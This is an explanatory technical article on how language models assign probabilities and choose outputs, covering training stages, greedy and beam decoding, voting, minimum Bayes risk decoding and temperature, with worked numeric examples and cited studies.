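# Most likely and best: how probability, temperature and reward select what a language model says

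## How a language model is trained and how it produces text

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every piece of text that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. To write an answer, a program picks one piece using those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating these steps until the answer ends.

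Two common explanations of a language model's output are each partly right. The first is that the model outputs the most likely continuation, because its developers trained it to predict text. The second is that it outputs whatever scores best, because its developers then trained it against a reward. These explanations can lead to different answers to the same question. Understanding when they do requires knowing what the model assigns probabilities to and how training changes those probabilities.

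### Tokens, logits and the softmax

A language model reads and produces text as *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. Five of the six models in *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, 2026) use a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. The smallest uses 64,256, so it needs more tokens for the same text.

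For each token in the vocabulary the network computes a raw score, the *logit*. Logits can be negative or large, and they add up to nothing in particular. A function with the name *softmax* turns them into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_w exp(z_w)

Here z_v is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose only two tokens, A and B, can begin an answer, and their logits are 0 and 0.405. The exponentials are 1 and about 1.5, and their sum is about 2.5, so the probabilities are about 0.4 and 0.6. Logits of 10 and 10.405 would give the same probabilities, because adding a constant to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor. Temperature changes the probabilities by stretching or shrinking the gaps between logits.

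### From the next token to the whole answer

The network only ever outputs probabilities for one next token. The chain rule of probability turns these into a probability for a complete answer. For a prompt x and an answer y with tokens y₁ to yₙ,

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. In real systems, the last factor is the probability of a special token that marks the end of the answer. Programmers usually add the logarithms of these probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves, because a computer can round a very small product down to zero.

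The two-token case can be extended by one more token, after which the answer ends. The token C always follows A, while B is followed by C with probability 0.55 or D with probability 0.45. The three complete answers are AC with probability 0.4 × 1 = 0.40, BC with 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33, and BD with 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27.

The conversion also works in reverse. Adding the probabilities of the answers that begin with B, 0.33 + 0.27, gives the first-token probability of B, 0.60. Dividing 0.33 by 0.60 gives the probability of C after B, 0.55. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) uses this two-way correspondence to explain how a model that outputs one token at a time can still look ahead. The probability of a first token is already a total over everything that could follow it. So "it only predicts the next word" describes the mechanism correctly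 but understates how much the prediction takes into account.

Calculating the probability of one given answer from next-token probabilities takes little computation, but doing so for every possible answer is infeasible. K2-Horizon's larger vocabulary allows about 63 billion strings of just two tokens, and each additional token multiplies that count by about 250,000.

### Why prediction training yields frequencies

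Training on text compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the token that actually came next. Bachmann and Nagarajan stress in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) that the model's input during training differs from its input when it writes. During training, the model gets the true text up to each position, even if it would have produced something else. This is called teacher forcing. When it writes, it gets its own earlier tokens.

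The penalty at each position is −log p(the token that came next), with natural logarithms throughout. The penalty is 0.51 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.6, and 4.61 if the probability was 0.01. The average penalty over the training text is the *cross-entropy loss*, and training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce it.

One might expect the best strategy to be putting everything on the likeliest token. It isn't. Suppose that in some context the true frequency of each next token v is q(v). Then the average loss is

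−Σ_v q(v) log p(v) = −Σ_v q(v) log q(v) + Σ_v q(v) log [q(v) / p(v)]

The first term on the right does not contain p, so training cannot change it. The second term is never negative and is zero only when p equals q.

If A follows 40% of the time and B 60%, a model that matches these frequencies has an average loss of 0.67. A model that puts 0.99 on B has a lower loss when B comes up (0.01 instead of 0.51) but a much higher one when A does (4.61 instead of 0.92). Its average loss is 1.85. A model that gave A no probability would have an infinite average loss.

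The two terms have names. The first is the *entropy* of q, the uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. The second is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_v q(v) log [q(v) / p(v)]

The divergence is the average extra loss from using the probabilities p when outcomes follow q. Nathan Lambert, in *Course Prereqs*, a refresher for his course on language-model training, warns that direction matters. In the example above, the divergence from the true frequencies to the overconfident model is 1.18, but it is 0.46 in the other direction. Because the two values can differ, the divergence is a distance only in a loose sense.

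Most long stretches of text occur only once in a training corpus, so a literal count would give the token that followed a probability of 1. A useful model has to generalise across similar contexts, and the "true frequency" is then that of the process that produced the text, which a finite network only approximates. The corpus is also a selected mix of sources. K2-Horizon's developers chose theirs by predicted benchmark scores, and about 10 trillion of the tokens in that mix are synthetic, meaning that other models generated them. For such a model, "likely" means likely in its training mix, which differs noticeably from what is likely in human writing.

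*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that training should give a model probabilities that roughly match how often it is right, at least on average over responses whose probability exceeds some threshold. If a small rescaling of all those probabilities together, followed by renormalising, would lower the loss, then further training should make that adjustment, provided the model is flexible enough. The paper cites OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model's probabilities matched its accuracy well after text prediction alone, though later training can worsen the match.

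### The stages of training

Developers build a deployed model in stages, and what the probabilities mean changes along the way.

*Pretraining* trains a model to predict the next token in a very large corpus. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual data, and then, with the same objective, on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. The result is a *base model*, which continues whatever text it is given, even a question. Lambert's RLHF Book gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model from Meta, continuing "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies George W. Bush and then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar of 2009, much as a web page might.

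*Fine-tuning on example answers*, or supervised fine-tuning, usually comes next. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model on them with the same cross-entropy loss, counting only the tokens of the response. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes this set-up for its experiments. The model still predicts text, but the text is now what a helpful respondent would write. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training recipe ChatGPT inherited, was trained on roughly 10,000 such examples. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million. The Tülu 3 version of Llama 405B completes the sentence about 2006 with Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

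*Reward training* drops the target text. What it has is a score for a complete answer, and no list of which tokens were right. The cross-entropy loss has nothing to work with there, so developers turn to reinforcement learning:

1. The model produces several answers to a prompt by sampling from its own probabilities.
2. A scoring procedure assigns each answer a number, the reward.
3. An update to the parameters makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable and those of low-scoring answers less so.
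4. The cycle repeats with the changed model.

The score can come from a *reward model*, a separate network trained on human or AI judgements about which of two answers is better. It learns to predict these judgements from the difference between the two answers' scores. The larger r(y) − r(y′) is, the higher the predicted chance that a judge prefers y to y′. Only differences matter, as with logits. The scores are estimates of quality and can be wrong. Where a program can check the answer, developers instead use a *verifiable reward*, based on whether code passes a unit test, for example, or whether an answer matches the known solution to a maths problem. The experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* used the simplest kind, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

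Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the *reference model*, π_ref, the model that reward training started from. The penalty is the KL divergence between the current model's distribution over whole answers and the reference model's, multiplied by a strength β. There are too many possible answers to sum over, so the training code averages the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities over answers it has already sampled for training. β can be very small, such as the 0.001 used in those same experiments.

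After reward training, researchers call the model a *policy*, a rule for choosing tokens, and its probabilities no longer predict other people's text. In a base model, a probability of 0.6 for B is a forecast that text like this continues with B six times in ten. In a policy, it is just how often the model will choose B if a program samples from it. The two readings are easy to mix up, perhaps because the network and the softmax are the same as before.

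The order of training stages is a convention, and recent models have been trained in other orders. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, went through a small round of supervised fine-tuning, a large round of reinforcement learning, a second round of fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, and then more reinforcement learning. K2-Horizon's developers trained five copies of their largest model with reinforcement learning, each for a different area, such as search or scientific reasoning. They then merged the weights and finished with supervised fine-tuning, which trains by imitation, so the finished model is a product of both imitation and reward.

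Companies with closed models disclose less, but what they disclose fits the same outline. Anthropic (2026) states that it pretrained Claude Sonnet 5.5 on large, diverse datasets and then gave it "substantial post-training", the field's term for all training after pretraining. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists instruction-tuning data, reinforcement learning data and human-preference data. Neither description gives the proportions.

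### Objective, distribution and decoding rule

Much confusion about what models output comes from running together the objective, the distribution and the decoding rule.

The *training objective* is the quantity that training minimizes or maximizes. Pretraining and fine-tuning minimize cross-entropy loss, while reward training maximizes reward, usually with a KL penalty. The objective is used only while training updates the parameters. The *learned distribution* is the set of probabilities that the trained network assigns to every possible next token in each context. By the chain rule, these also determine the probability of every possible answer. The *decoding rule* is the procedure that uses those probabilities to produce text. It is code outside the network, so an engineer can change it without retraining the model.

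*Greedy decoding* takes the most probable token at every step. *Sampling* draws each token at random according to its probability, usually after an adjustment for temperature. In the small example, with the same parameters and prompt, greedy decoding always produces B as the first token, while plain sampling produces B 60% of the time.

A model trained to predict the next token therefore does not necessarily output the most likely token. Cross-entropy training pushes the model towards the full set of next-token frequencies. Greedy decoding discards most of that information, which the training objective does not require. Reward training makes training and decoding somewhat less separate, because a decoding rule produces the answers that are scored, and the model adapts to whichever rule its developers used.

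### One example with three different winners

We can now assign rewards to the three answers from the small example, like a grader giving no marks to AC, half marks to BC and full marks to BD.

| Answer | First token | Second token | Probability of the answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | A, 0.4 | C, 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| BC | B, 0.6 | C, 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| BD | B, 0.6 | D, 0.45 | 0.27 | 1 |

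Greedy decoding picks B, because 0.6 is higher than 0.4, and then C, because 0.55 is higher than 0.45, so its answer is BC. The most probable complete answer is AC. The best answer, BD, is the least probable of the three.

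## What "most likely" means: the next token, the whole answer and the typical answer

"Most likely" can refer to at least four things. The *most probable next token* is the token greedy decoding picks at each step. The *mode* is the complete answer with the highest probability. A *typical sample* is the kind of answer that plain sampling, with no temperature adjustment, usually produces. The *most probable conclusion* is the result, such as a number or a "yes", with the highest total probability across all the wordings and lines of reasoning that lead to it.

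In the small example, greedy decoding produces BC, the mode is AC, and a sample can easily be any of the three answers. For the fourth notion, suppose AC ends in "no", and BC and BD are two arguments for "yes". "Yes" then has a total probability of 0.60, even though the single most probable answer ends in "no".

### Greedy decoding and beam search

Greedy decoding misses the mode here because it chooses one token at a time. *Characterizing Tradeoffs in Language Model Decoding with Informational Interpretations* (Chang, Cohen and Sung, 2023) describes greedy decoding formally as maximising the expected log-probability of the next token, with no term for anything after it. B's probability of 0.6 is the total for all the answers that begin with B. If that total were split evenly among 100 answers, greedy decoding would still start with B and end with an answer of probability 0.006, while AC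 stayed at 0.40.

*Beam search* reduces this problem by keeping several partial answers. At each step the program extends every partial answer by every possible token, calculates the probability of each result, and keeps the K most probable. K is the beam width, and a width of 1 is greedy decoding. In the small example, with a width of 2, the program keeps both A and B after the first step, compares AC, BC and BD after the second, and finds AC.

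Beam search can still miss the mode. Suppose that three first tokens have probabilities of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, that the first two each split evenly over two continuations, and that the third has only one. The mode begins with the third token and has a probability of 0.30, while the other four answers have 0.175 each, but a beam of width 2 drops the third token at the first step. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, gives 2 to 5 as the usual range of widths. According to *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, beam search works well when output length is fairly predictable, as in translation and summarisation, and less well for dialogue or stories.

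### Why the mode can be unlike ordinary text

A better search may not help, because the most likely sequence, called the mode, can itself be strange. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, heads is the more likely result on every toss, so the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. Greedy decoding and a perfect search would both choose that sequence, but its probability is 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³, so in practice nobody tossing the coin will ever see it.

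Any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails is even less probable than all heads, by a factor of about 11 million. But there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such sequences and only one with all heads. Together, the sequences with 60 heads have a probability of 8%, and those with 50 to 70 heads have about 97%. The most likely number of heads is therefore 60, although the most likely sequence has 100, because the probability of a given number of heads is the total for all the sequences with that number.

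In information theory, a sequence of tosses is typical if its average −log p per toss is close to the entropy of the coin, which is 0.67 here. A long random sequence almost always meets this condition. For 100 heads the average is only 0.51, so that sequence is too predictable to be typical.

Text is also a long series of choices, and less likely words appear in real text at a fairly steady rate. Always choosing the most likely word removes them, which makes the text atypical. This doesn't make the mode bad, since a text without spelling mistakes may also be atypical, and better for it. Experiments are needed to find out whether a language model's most probable texts are good.

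### Experiments on the most probable text, 2019–2020

Translation was the natural place to start because translation systems used beam search to look for the mode. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found a way to search that is guaranteed to find it. Adding a token can't raise a text's probability, so a program can abandon any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far. This rules out enough possibilities for the search to finish. Stahlberg and Byrne ran it on 2,169 English sentences with a model that translated into German.

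For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, containing only the end token. Greedy decoding failed to find the most probable translation for 73.6% of the sentences, and beam search with a width of 10 failed for 57.7%. These failures made the two methods usable. On BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation, beam search scored 30.3, greedy decoding 29.3 and exact search 2.1.

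An empty output can be the most probable one because its probability has only one factor in the chain rule, the probability of the end token. A good 20-token translation whose tokens each have a probability of 0.6 has a total probability of about 1 in 27,000. If the model gives the end token a probability of 1 in 10,000 at the start, the empty translation is more probable. The problem grows with sentence length, and for almost all sentences above 40 tokens the most probable translation was empty. Exact search did badly mainly because it compared texts of different lengths. When Stahlberg and Byrne forced the search to match the length of the human translation, on the roughly half of the test set where this was feasible, exact search scored 37.9 against 37.0 for ordinary beam search.

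In open-ended writing, the usual failure was repetition. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, gave GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI base model, the openings of web documents and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method. They counted a text as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. They also measured *perplexity*, the exponential of the average penalty per token. A perplexity of 12 means that the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities was about 1 in 12.

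| Text | Repetitive texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.28% | 12.38 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, width 16 | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Plain sampling | 0.22% | 22.73 |

The model gave the human text a far lower probability than the greedy text, and beam search also found text that was more probable than the human text, so a failure to search hard enough cannot explain the loops. Wider beams reduced repetition, but largely because they produced shorter texts. With one prompt, about English-speaking unicorns, beams of 64 or more ended the text immediately.

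Holtzman and colleagues found that the probability of a phrase rises each time the text repeats it, so after a few rounds the most likely next token is nearly always the one that continues the loop. They conjectured that the gap between human text and the most probable text is a property of language itself, because people avoid stating the obvious. They also found that plain sampling produced text that was less probable than human text and often incoherent. They attributed this to the tens of thousands of unlikely tokens whose combined probability the model overestimates.

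Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, asked how much of a translation model's probability the mode represents. (MAP, or maximum a posteriori, decoding seeks the mode.) They drew 1,000 plain samples per sentence from models that translated between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali. On sentences like those in the training data, the distinct translations among these samples together held between 16% and 58% of the total probability on average, depending on the language pair. On test sentences in Sinhala and Nepali, the figure was below 1%. The empty translation appeared for only some sentences, and for those it made up about one in 1,000 draws.

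As with the coin, an output can be the most probable one and still be so rare that we learn little about the distribution from it. The samples also matched human translations in length and word use better than beam search outputs did, which suggests that the models had learned more about translation than their modes showed. Individual samples were still worse translations than beam search outputs, averaging 22.4 across the test sets on METEOR, another overlap score, compared with 28.6 for beam search.

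Most of these results leave open whether length is the whole problem. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, ruled out differences in length by fixing it at 30 tokens. They had 146 crowdworkers rate 100 GPT-2 continuations chosen to cover a wide range of probabilities. Ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58, an average token probability of about 1 in 7, and then fell. Text well above that point mostly repeated itself, while text below it was reasonable and text far below it was nonsense. Zhang and colleagues called the drop in quality at high probability the *likelihood trap*. Fewer than 0.5% of ordinary samples landed beyond the turning point, so a program is unlikely to reach it unless it searches for high-probability text.

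### Is the model at fault?

One can accept these results and still defend likelihood as a goal. The models were small by present standards, and a better model might give its highest probability to a good answer. Stahlberg and Byrne described the empty translations as a failure of the model, and their strongest system ranked an empty translation as most likely for only 25.8% of sentences, half the rate of their main system.

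Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that even a perfectly trained model can have a bad mode. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of 10 useless outputs instead. Each good translation has a probability of (1 − ε)/20 and each useless output ε/10, so the mode is good as long as ε is below one third. Now suppose the task is to write an abstract for a scientific paper, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally good ones. The mode is good only if ε is below about 8 × 10⁻³⁰, and no real corpus is that clean. The good answers together have nearly all the probability, but it is spread over so many texts that a rare useless output is more likely than any one of them.

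The same paper gives an example that favours the mode, in which each word of a 100-word story has a one in ten chance of being misspelled. Samples from a perfect model of these stories contain ten mistakes on average, and only about 3 in 100,000 have none, but the most probable story has none. Seeking the mode therefore removes errors that are scattered and individually unlikely, but it is vulnerable to errors that always take the same form, such as an empty answer or a copy of the question.

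Yoshida and colleagues then ran exact searches with 1,000 prompts on LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, and two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. The mode was empty for 70.7% of the prompts with the base model, and for 16% and 7.7% with the fine-tuned versions, whose training examples always contained a full reply. Modes tended to be sensible for prompts with a single factual answer and empty for open-ended ones. Better training data therefore makes empty modes much rarer, but those that remain follow the pattern that the argument about abstracts predicts.

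Evidence from newer models is similarly mixed. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, found that greedy decoding still sends open reasoning models into loops. One small model looped in 30% of its responses, compared with only 4% for the larger model it had learned from. A perfect copy of the larger model would loop no more often than the original, so at least some of the small model's looping comes from imperfect learning. Researchers still disagree about whether repetition comes mainly from the training text or from the trained network. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) points out that the experiments able to show a cause have each used few models and a single training recipe.

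On a narrow question, the most likely answer can be the right one. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for an answer to a constrained puzzle that was both better and more likely than the one GPT-4o mini gave, and found none. The greedy answer was correct, and its log-probability was 19.8 higher than the alternative's. This is only one puzzle, but it fits the finding that the most likely answers are sensible when there is little room for variation.

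The broadest recent test is Zenn and Geiping's *When are likely answers right?* (2026), which compared eight decoding methods on six benchmarks, using open-weight Qwen and Olmo models with at most about 8 billion parameters. Across different questions in a benchmark, more probable answers were usually correct more often, most clearly on a set of competition maths problems. Among 32 answers to the same question, the correlation between probability and correctness averaged about zero on every benchmark except that maths set. Methods that found more probable answers did not reliably find more correct ones.

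The two findings are compatible. A model's answers to questions that are easy for it are probably both confident and right. Probability therefore helps to show which questions the model can handle, but it is usually little help in choosing between answers to the same question. The correlation was stronger where the models were more accurate, so probability might be a better guide to that choice in larger models.

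The defence of likelihood is therefore partly right. Better models and cleaner data remove many empty answers and loops, especially for questions with one correct reply, but they can't remove the coin effect, which holds even when every probability is exact. Developers have mostly stopped looking for the mode in open-ended writing. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that conversational and creative systems have largely abandoned beam search. The pull towards short texts can also return when training itself sharpens a model's whole-answer likelihood.

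### Voting for the likeliest conclusion

For a maths problem, nobody minds which of many correct derivations the model writes. What matters is the final answer a, and its probability is a total over every line of reasoning r that leads to it:

p(a | x) = Σ_r p(r, a | x)

No program can list all the lines of reasoning, but sampling can estimate each answer's total probability. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced *self-consistency*, which samples many solutions, discards the reasoning and returns the most common final answer. With plain sampling, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability as the number of samples grows. In the small example, "yes" would win with about 60% of the votes, even though the most likely single solution gives a different answer.

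Wang and colleagues took 40 samples per question. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5% with greedy decoding and 74.4% with voting. A weak model, UL2-20B, gained much less, going from 4.1% to 7.3%. These models are long outdated, but the reason voting helped still applies. Correct solutions agree on the final answer, while wrong ones tend to give different answers. If the right answer has a probability of 30% and fourteen wrong ones have 5% each, a single sample is usually wrong, but a vote over enough samples is almost always right.

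The same arithmetic can make voting less accurate than a single sample. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer the other 60%, a majority vote over many samples will almost always be wrong. Voting finds the final answer the model is most likely to give, so taking more samples doesn't help when that answer is wrong.

When Wang and colleagues weighted each solution's vote by the probability of the full solution, PaLM's score on GSM8K fell from 74.4% to 59.9%. Probable solutions already turn up more often, so weighting counts their probability twice. Suppose that "yes" has three arguments with a probability of 0.2 each and "no" has one with 0.4. A plain vote favours "yes" by 0.6 to 0.4, but a weighted vote adds up the squared probabilities and favours "no" by 0.16 to 0.12. Weighting by average probability per token barely lowered the score (to 74.1%),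 because the solutions were nearly equal by that measure. Zenn and Geiping found that plain majority votes also tend to beat probability-weighted ones with recent Qwen models.

### Choosing the answer with the lowest expected cost

Voting needs final answers that a program can match, and two translations or summaries are almost never identical. *Minimum Bayes risk decoding* replaces the match with a degree of similarity. It uses a utility function u(y, h), which measures how good answer h would be if y were the right one, and picks the answer with the highest expected utility under the model's probabilities:

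ŷ = argmax_h Σ_y p(y | x) · u(y, h)

The name comes from the equivalent version that minimises expected loss. The sum again has too many terms to compute, so a program usually draws a set of samples, compares each with all the others, and keeps the one with the highest average similarity.

The choice of utility determines which kind of "most likely" answer the rule selects. The table gives the expected utility of each answer in the small example under three definitions of utility. The last definition is the share of positions at which two answers have the same token.

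| Answer | Identical text | Same conclusion | Share of matching tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.565 |
| BC | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.665 |
| BD | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.435 |

If only identical text counts as a match, the rule selects the mode, AC. If the conclusion counts, the rule becomes self-consistency and selects "yes", with a tie between the two arguments for it. If matching tokens count, it selects BC, which has something in common with both of the others. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) shows that the first two are special cases of the general rule, as are several other methods that researchers had invented separately. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) interprets the "consensus" results of the reasoning models o1, o3 and DeepSeek R1 in the same way. BD, the answer with the highest reward, does not win outright under any of the three,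 because they measure agreement between answers and have no separate measure of quality.

The rule tends to avoid empty translations. An empty text may be the most probable one, but it has a low expected utility because it resembles none of the other samples. Eikema and Aziz tested the rule with 30 samples per sentence and METEOR as the utility. On the Sinhala and Nepali test sets it scored 26.0 against 24.3 for beam search, while on German it scored 34.4 against 37.1. It did best where the models were most uncertain, which is where the single most probable text should be least informative. However, Eikema and Aziz also used METEOR to score the results, and Bertsch and colleagues note that the rule generally improves scores most on whichever measure it uses as its utility.

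It also inherits the faults of that measure. In work that Bertsch and colleagues review, using BLEU as the utility favoured short sentences. Using COMET, a neural network that scores translations, led to more errors in names and numbers because COMET was not sensitive enough to them. Human readers preferred different settings from those that produced the highest score.

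## Temperature: sharpening each token or sharpening the whole answer

Most deployed systems neither search for the mode nor hold a vote. They sample, and the main setting that controls the sampling is the *temperature*, T. Before choosing each token, the program divides every logit by T and then applies the softmax as usual. This has the same effect as raising each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1:

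p_T(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / Σ_w p(w)^(1/T)

Here is what the formula does to three tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.783 | 0.600 | 0.473 |
| Second | 0.196 | 0.300 | 0.334 |
| Third | 0.022 | 0.100 | 0.193 |

At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the program squares the probabilities to get 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and divides each by their sum, 0.46. At T = 2 it takes square roots instead. The first token is twice as likely as the second at T = 1, four times at T = 0.5, and 1.4 times at T = 2. The ranking of the tokens never changes. As T approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 1, which is greedy decoding. As T grows, all tokens approach equal probability.

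The name "temperature" comes from physics, where the same formula gives the probability that a system at a given temperature is in each of its energy states. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the statistical use of the formula to 1958, when Cox used it to test whether a set of forecasts varied too much or too little.

### What temperature sampling maximises

Temperature can look like an arbitrary dose of randomness, but Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, show that it solves an exact problem. Among all distributions q over the next token, p_T is the one that maximises

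Σ_v q(v) log p(v) + T · H(q), where H(q) = −Σ_v q(v) log q(v)

The first term is the average log-probability of the chosen token, and greedy decoding maximises this term alone. The second is T times the entropy of q, so a higher temperature gives more weight to spreading probability across tokens.

A short proof uses the KL divergence. Write Z for the sum Σ_w p(w)^(1/T). Then log p(v) = T log p_T(v) + T log Z, and substituting this into the objective turns it into

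T log Z − T · KL(q ‖ p_T)

Only the divergence depends on q, and it reaches its minimum of zero when q equals p_T. For the three tokens at T = 0.5, the objective is −0.388 for p_T, −0.449 for plain sampling and −0.511 for greedy decoding.

Chang and colleagues arrange the same objective in a way that shows what different temperatures do:

(1 − T) · Σ_v q(v) log p(v) − T · KL(q ‖ p)

At T = 1 the first term disappears, and the best q is p itself. Sampling then reproduces the distribution the model learned, including any probability it gives to mistakes. At T = 0.5, likelihood and faithfulness to the model have equal weight. Above 1, the first term changes sign and favours tokens with low probability under the model.

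### Removing unlikely tokens

High temperatures raise the combined probability of the many tokens that hardly ever fit. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.99 at T = 1 and divides the remaining 0.01 evenly among 10,000 others, those others together have a 20% chance of being sampled at T = 1.3, about 50% at T = 1.5 and 91% at T = 2.

Truncation rules remove such tokens before the program samples. *Top-k* keeps the k most probable tokens. *Top-p*, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *Min-p* keeps every token that has at least a fixed fraction of the top token's probability. The program then rescales the remaining tokens' probabilities. *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), which introduced min-p, reported that min-p beat top-p on quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025),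 in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, dispute this. They reanalysed the original human ratings and, after correcting for the number of tests, found that min-p had a significant advantage in only one of 12 comparisons, for quality against plain sampling at T = 3. On GSM8K, min-p had no consistent advantage once every rule had the same amount of tuning.

The order of temperature and truncation matters for top-p and min-p. With the three tokens above and a min-p fraction of 0.2, truncating first removes the third token, because its probability of 0.1 is less than a fifth of the top token's 0.6. Applying T = 2 first keeps the third token, because its probability rises to 0.193, which is more than a fifth of the top token's new probability of 0.473.

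### Why low temperature does not sharpen whole answers

A user who sets T = 0.5 might expect it to square the probabilities of complete answers too, which would make the most probable answers more common. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call this "a common misconception". The distribution that does raise whole answers to a power α is the *power distribution*:

P_α(y) = p(y)^α / Σ_y′ p(y′)^α

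The sum runs over all complete answers. Token-level temperature with T = 1/α instead gives an answer of n tokens the probability

p(y)^α / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ), where Z_t = Σ_v p(v | y₁ … y_t₋₁)^α

Both methods start from the same numerator for each answer, but the power distribution divides it by one number shared by all answers, while token-level temperature divides it by a number that depends on the steps the answer went through. When α is above 1, Z_t equals 1 at a step where the model is certain and shrinks as the model's probability spreads over more tokens. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger result, so low temperature favours answers that pass through uncertain steps more than the power distribution does.

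In the small example at T = 0.5, Z for the first step is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whichever token comes first. After A, C is certain, so the second Z is 1 and AC has a probability of 0.16 / 0.52 = 0.308. After B, the second Z is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, so BC has a probability of 0.1089 / (0.52 × 0.505) = 0.415. The power distribution with α = 2 divides all three squared probabilities by their sum, 0.3418. The table also shows the results for T = 0.25.

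| Answer | T = 1 | Token-level, T = 0.5 | Power, α = 2 | Token-level, T = 0.25 | Power, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 0.400 | 0.308 | 0.468 | 0.165 | 0.598 |
| BC | 0.330 | 0.415 | 0.319 | 0.577 | 0.277 |
| BD | 0.270 | 0.278 | 0.213 | 0.258 | 0.124 |

Lowering the ordinary temperature has made the most probable answer, AC, rarer. At T = 0, token-level sampling always gives the greedy answer, BC, whereas under the power distribution the probability of AC approaches 1 as α grows.

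The power distribution can also be written as a rule for choosing one token at a time. Let s be the text so far, v a candidate for the next token, and f a possible future, meaning all the tokens after v. The two methods give v these weights:

- power distribution: Σ_f p(s, v, f)^α
- token-level temperature: (Σ_f p(s, v, f))^α

One is a sum of powers and the other a power of a sum. They generally differ when α is not 1 and v has more than one possible future. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, use the chain rule to separate the part that both methods share:

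P_α(v | s) ∝ p(v | s)^α · ζ(v), where ζ(v) = Σ_f p(f | s, v)^α

The first part is the ordinary low-temperature weight. The second, ζ, is a lookahead factor, which equals 1 if v has only one possible future and 1/N if v has N equally likely futures and α is 2. In the example, ζ is 1 for A and 0.505 for B, so the weights are 0.16 for A and 0.36 × 0.505 = 0.182 for B. This gives A a probability of 0.468, compared with 0.308 without the lookahead factor. At the last token no future remains, so the two rules agree.

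Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) prove that token-level sampling and the power distribution can put nearly all their probability on different answers, even when the answers are only two tokens long. Their paper, *Reasoning with Sampling*, is a follow-up to Karan and Du's paper and has the same main title. For example, the first token might be either A, with probability 1/11 and a single continuation, or B, with probability 10/11 and 10,000 equally likely continuations. At T = 0.5, token-level sampling starts with A about 1% of the time, while sampling from the power distribution with α = 2 does so about 99% of the time.

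Raising the temperature never lowers the entropy, or variety, of a single choice, but Mattei and Loureiro warn that the same may not be true of text. In the small example, lowering T from 1 to 0.8 slightly raises the entropy over complete answers, from 1.086 to 1.090, because more samples begin with B and then face a second choice. Shih, Sadigh and Ermon had earlier called token-level temperature "myopic" in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (2023) and fine-tuned models to imitate temperature applied to whole texts.

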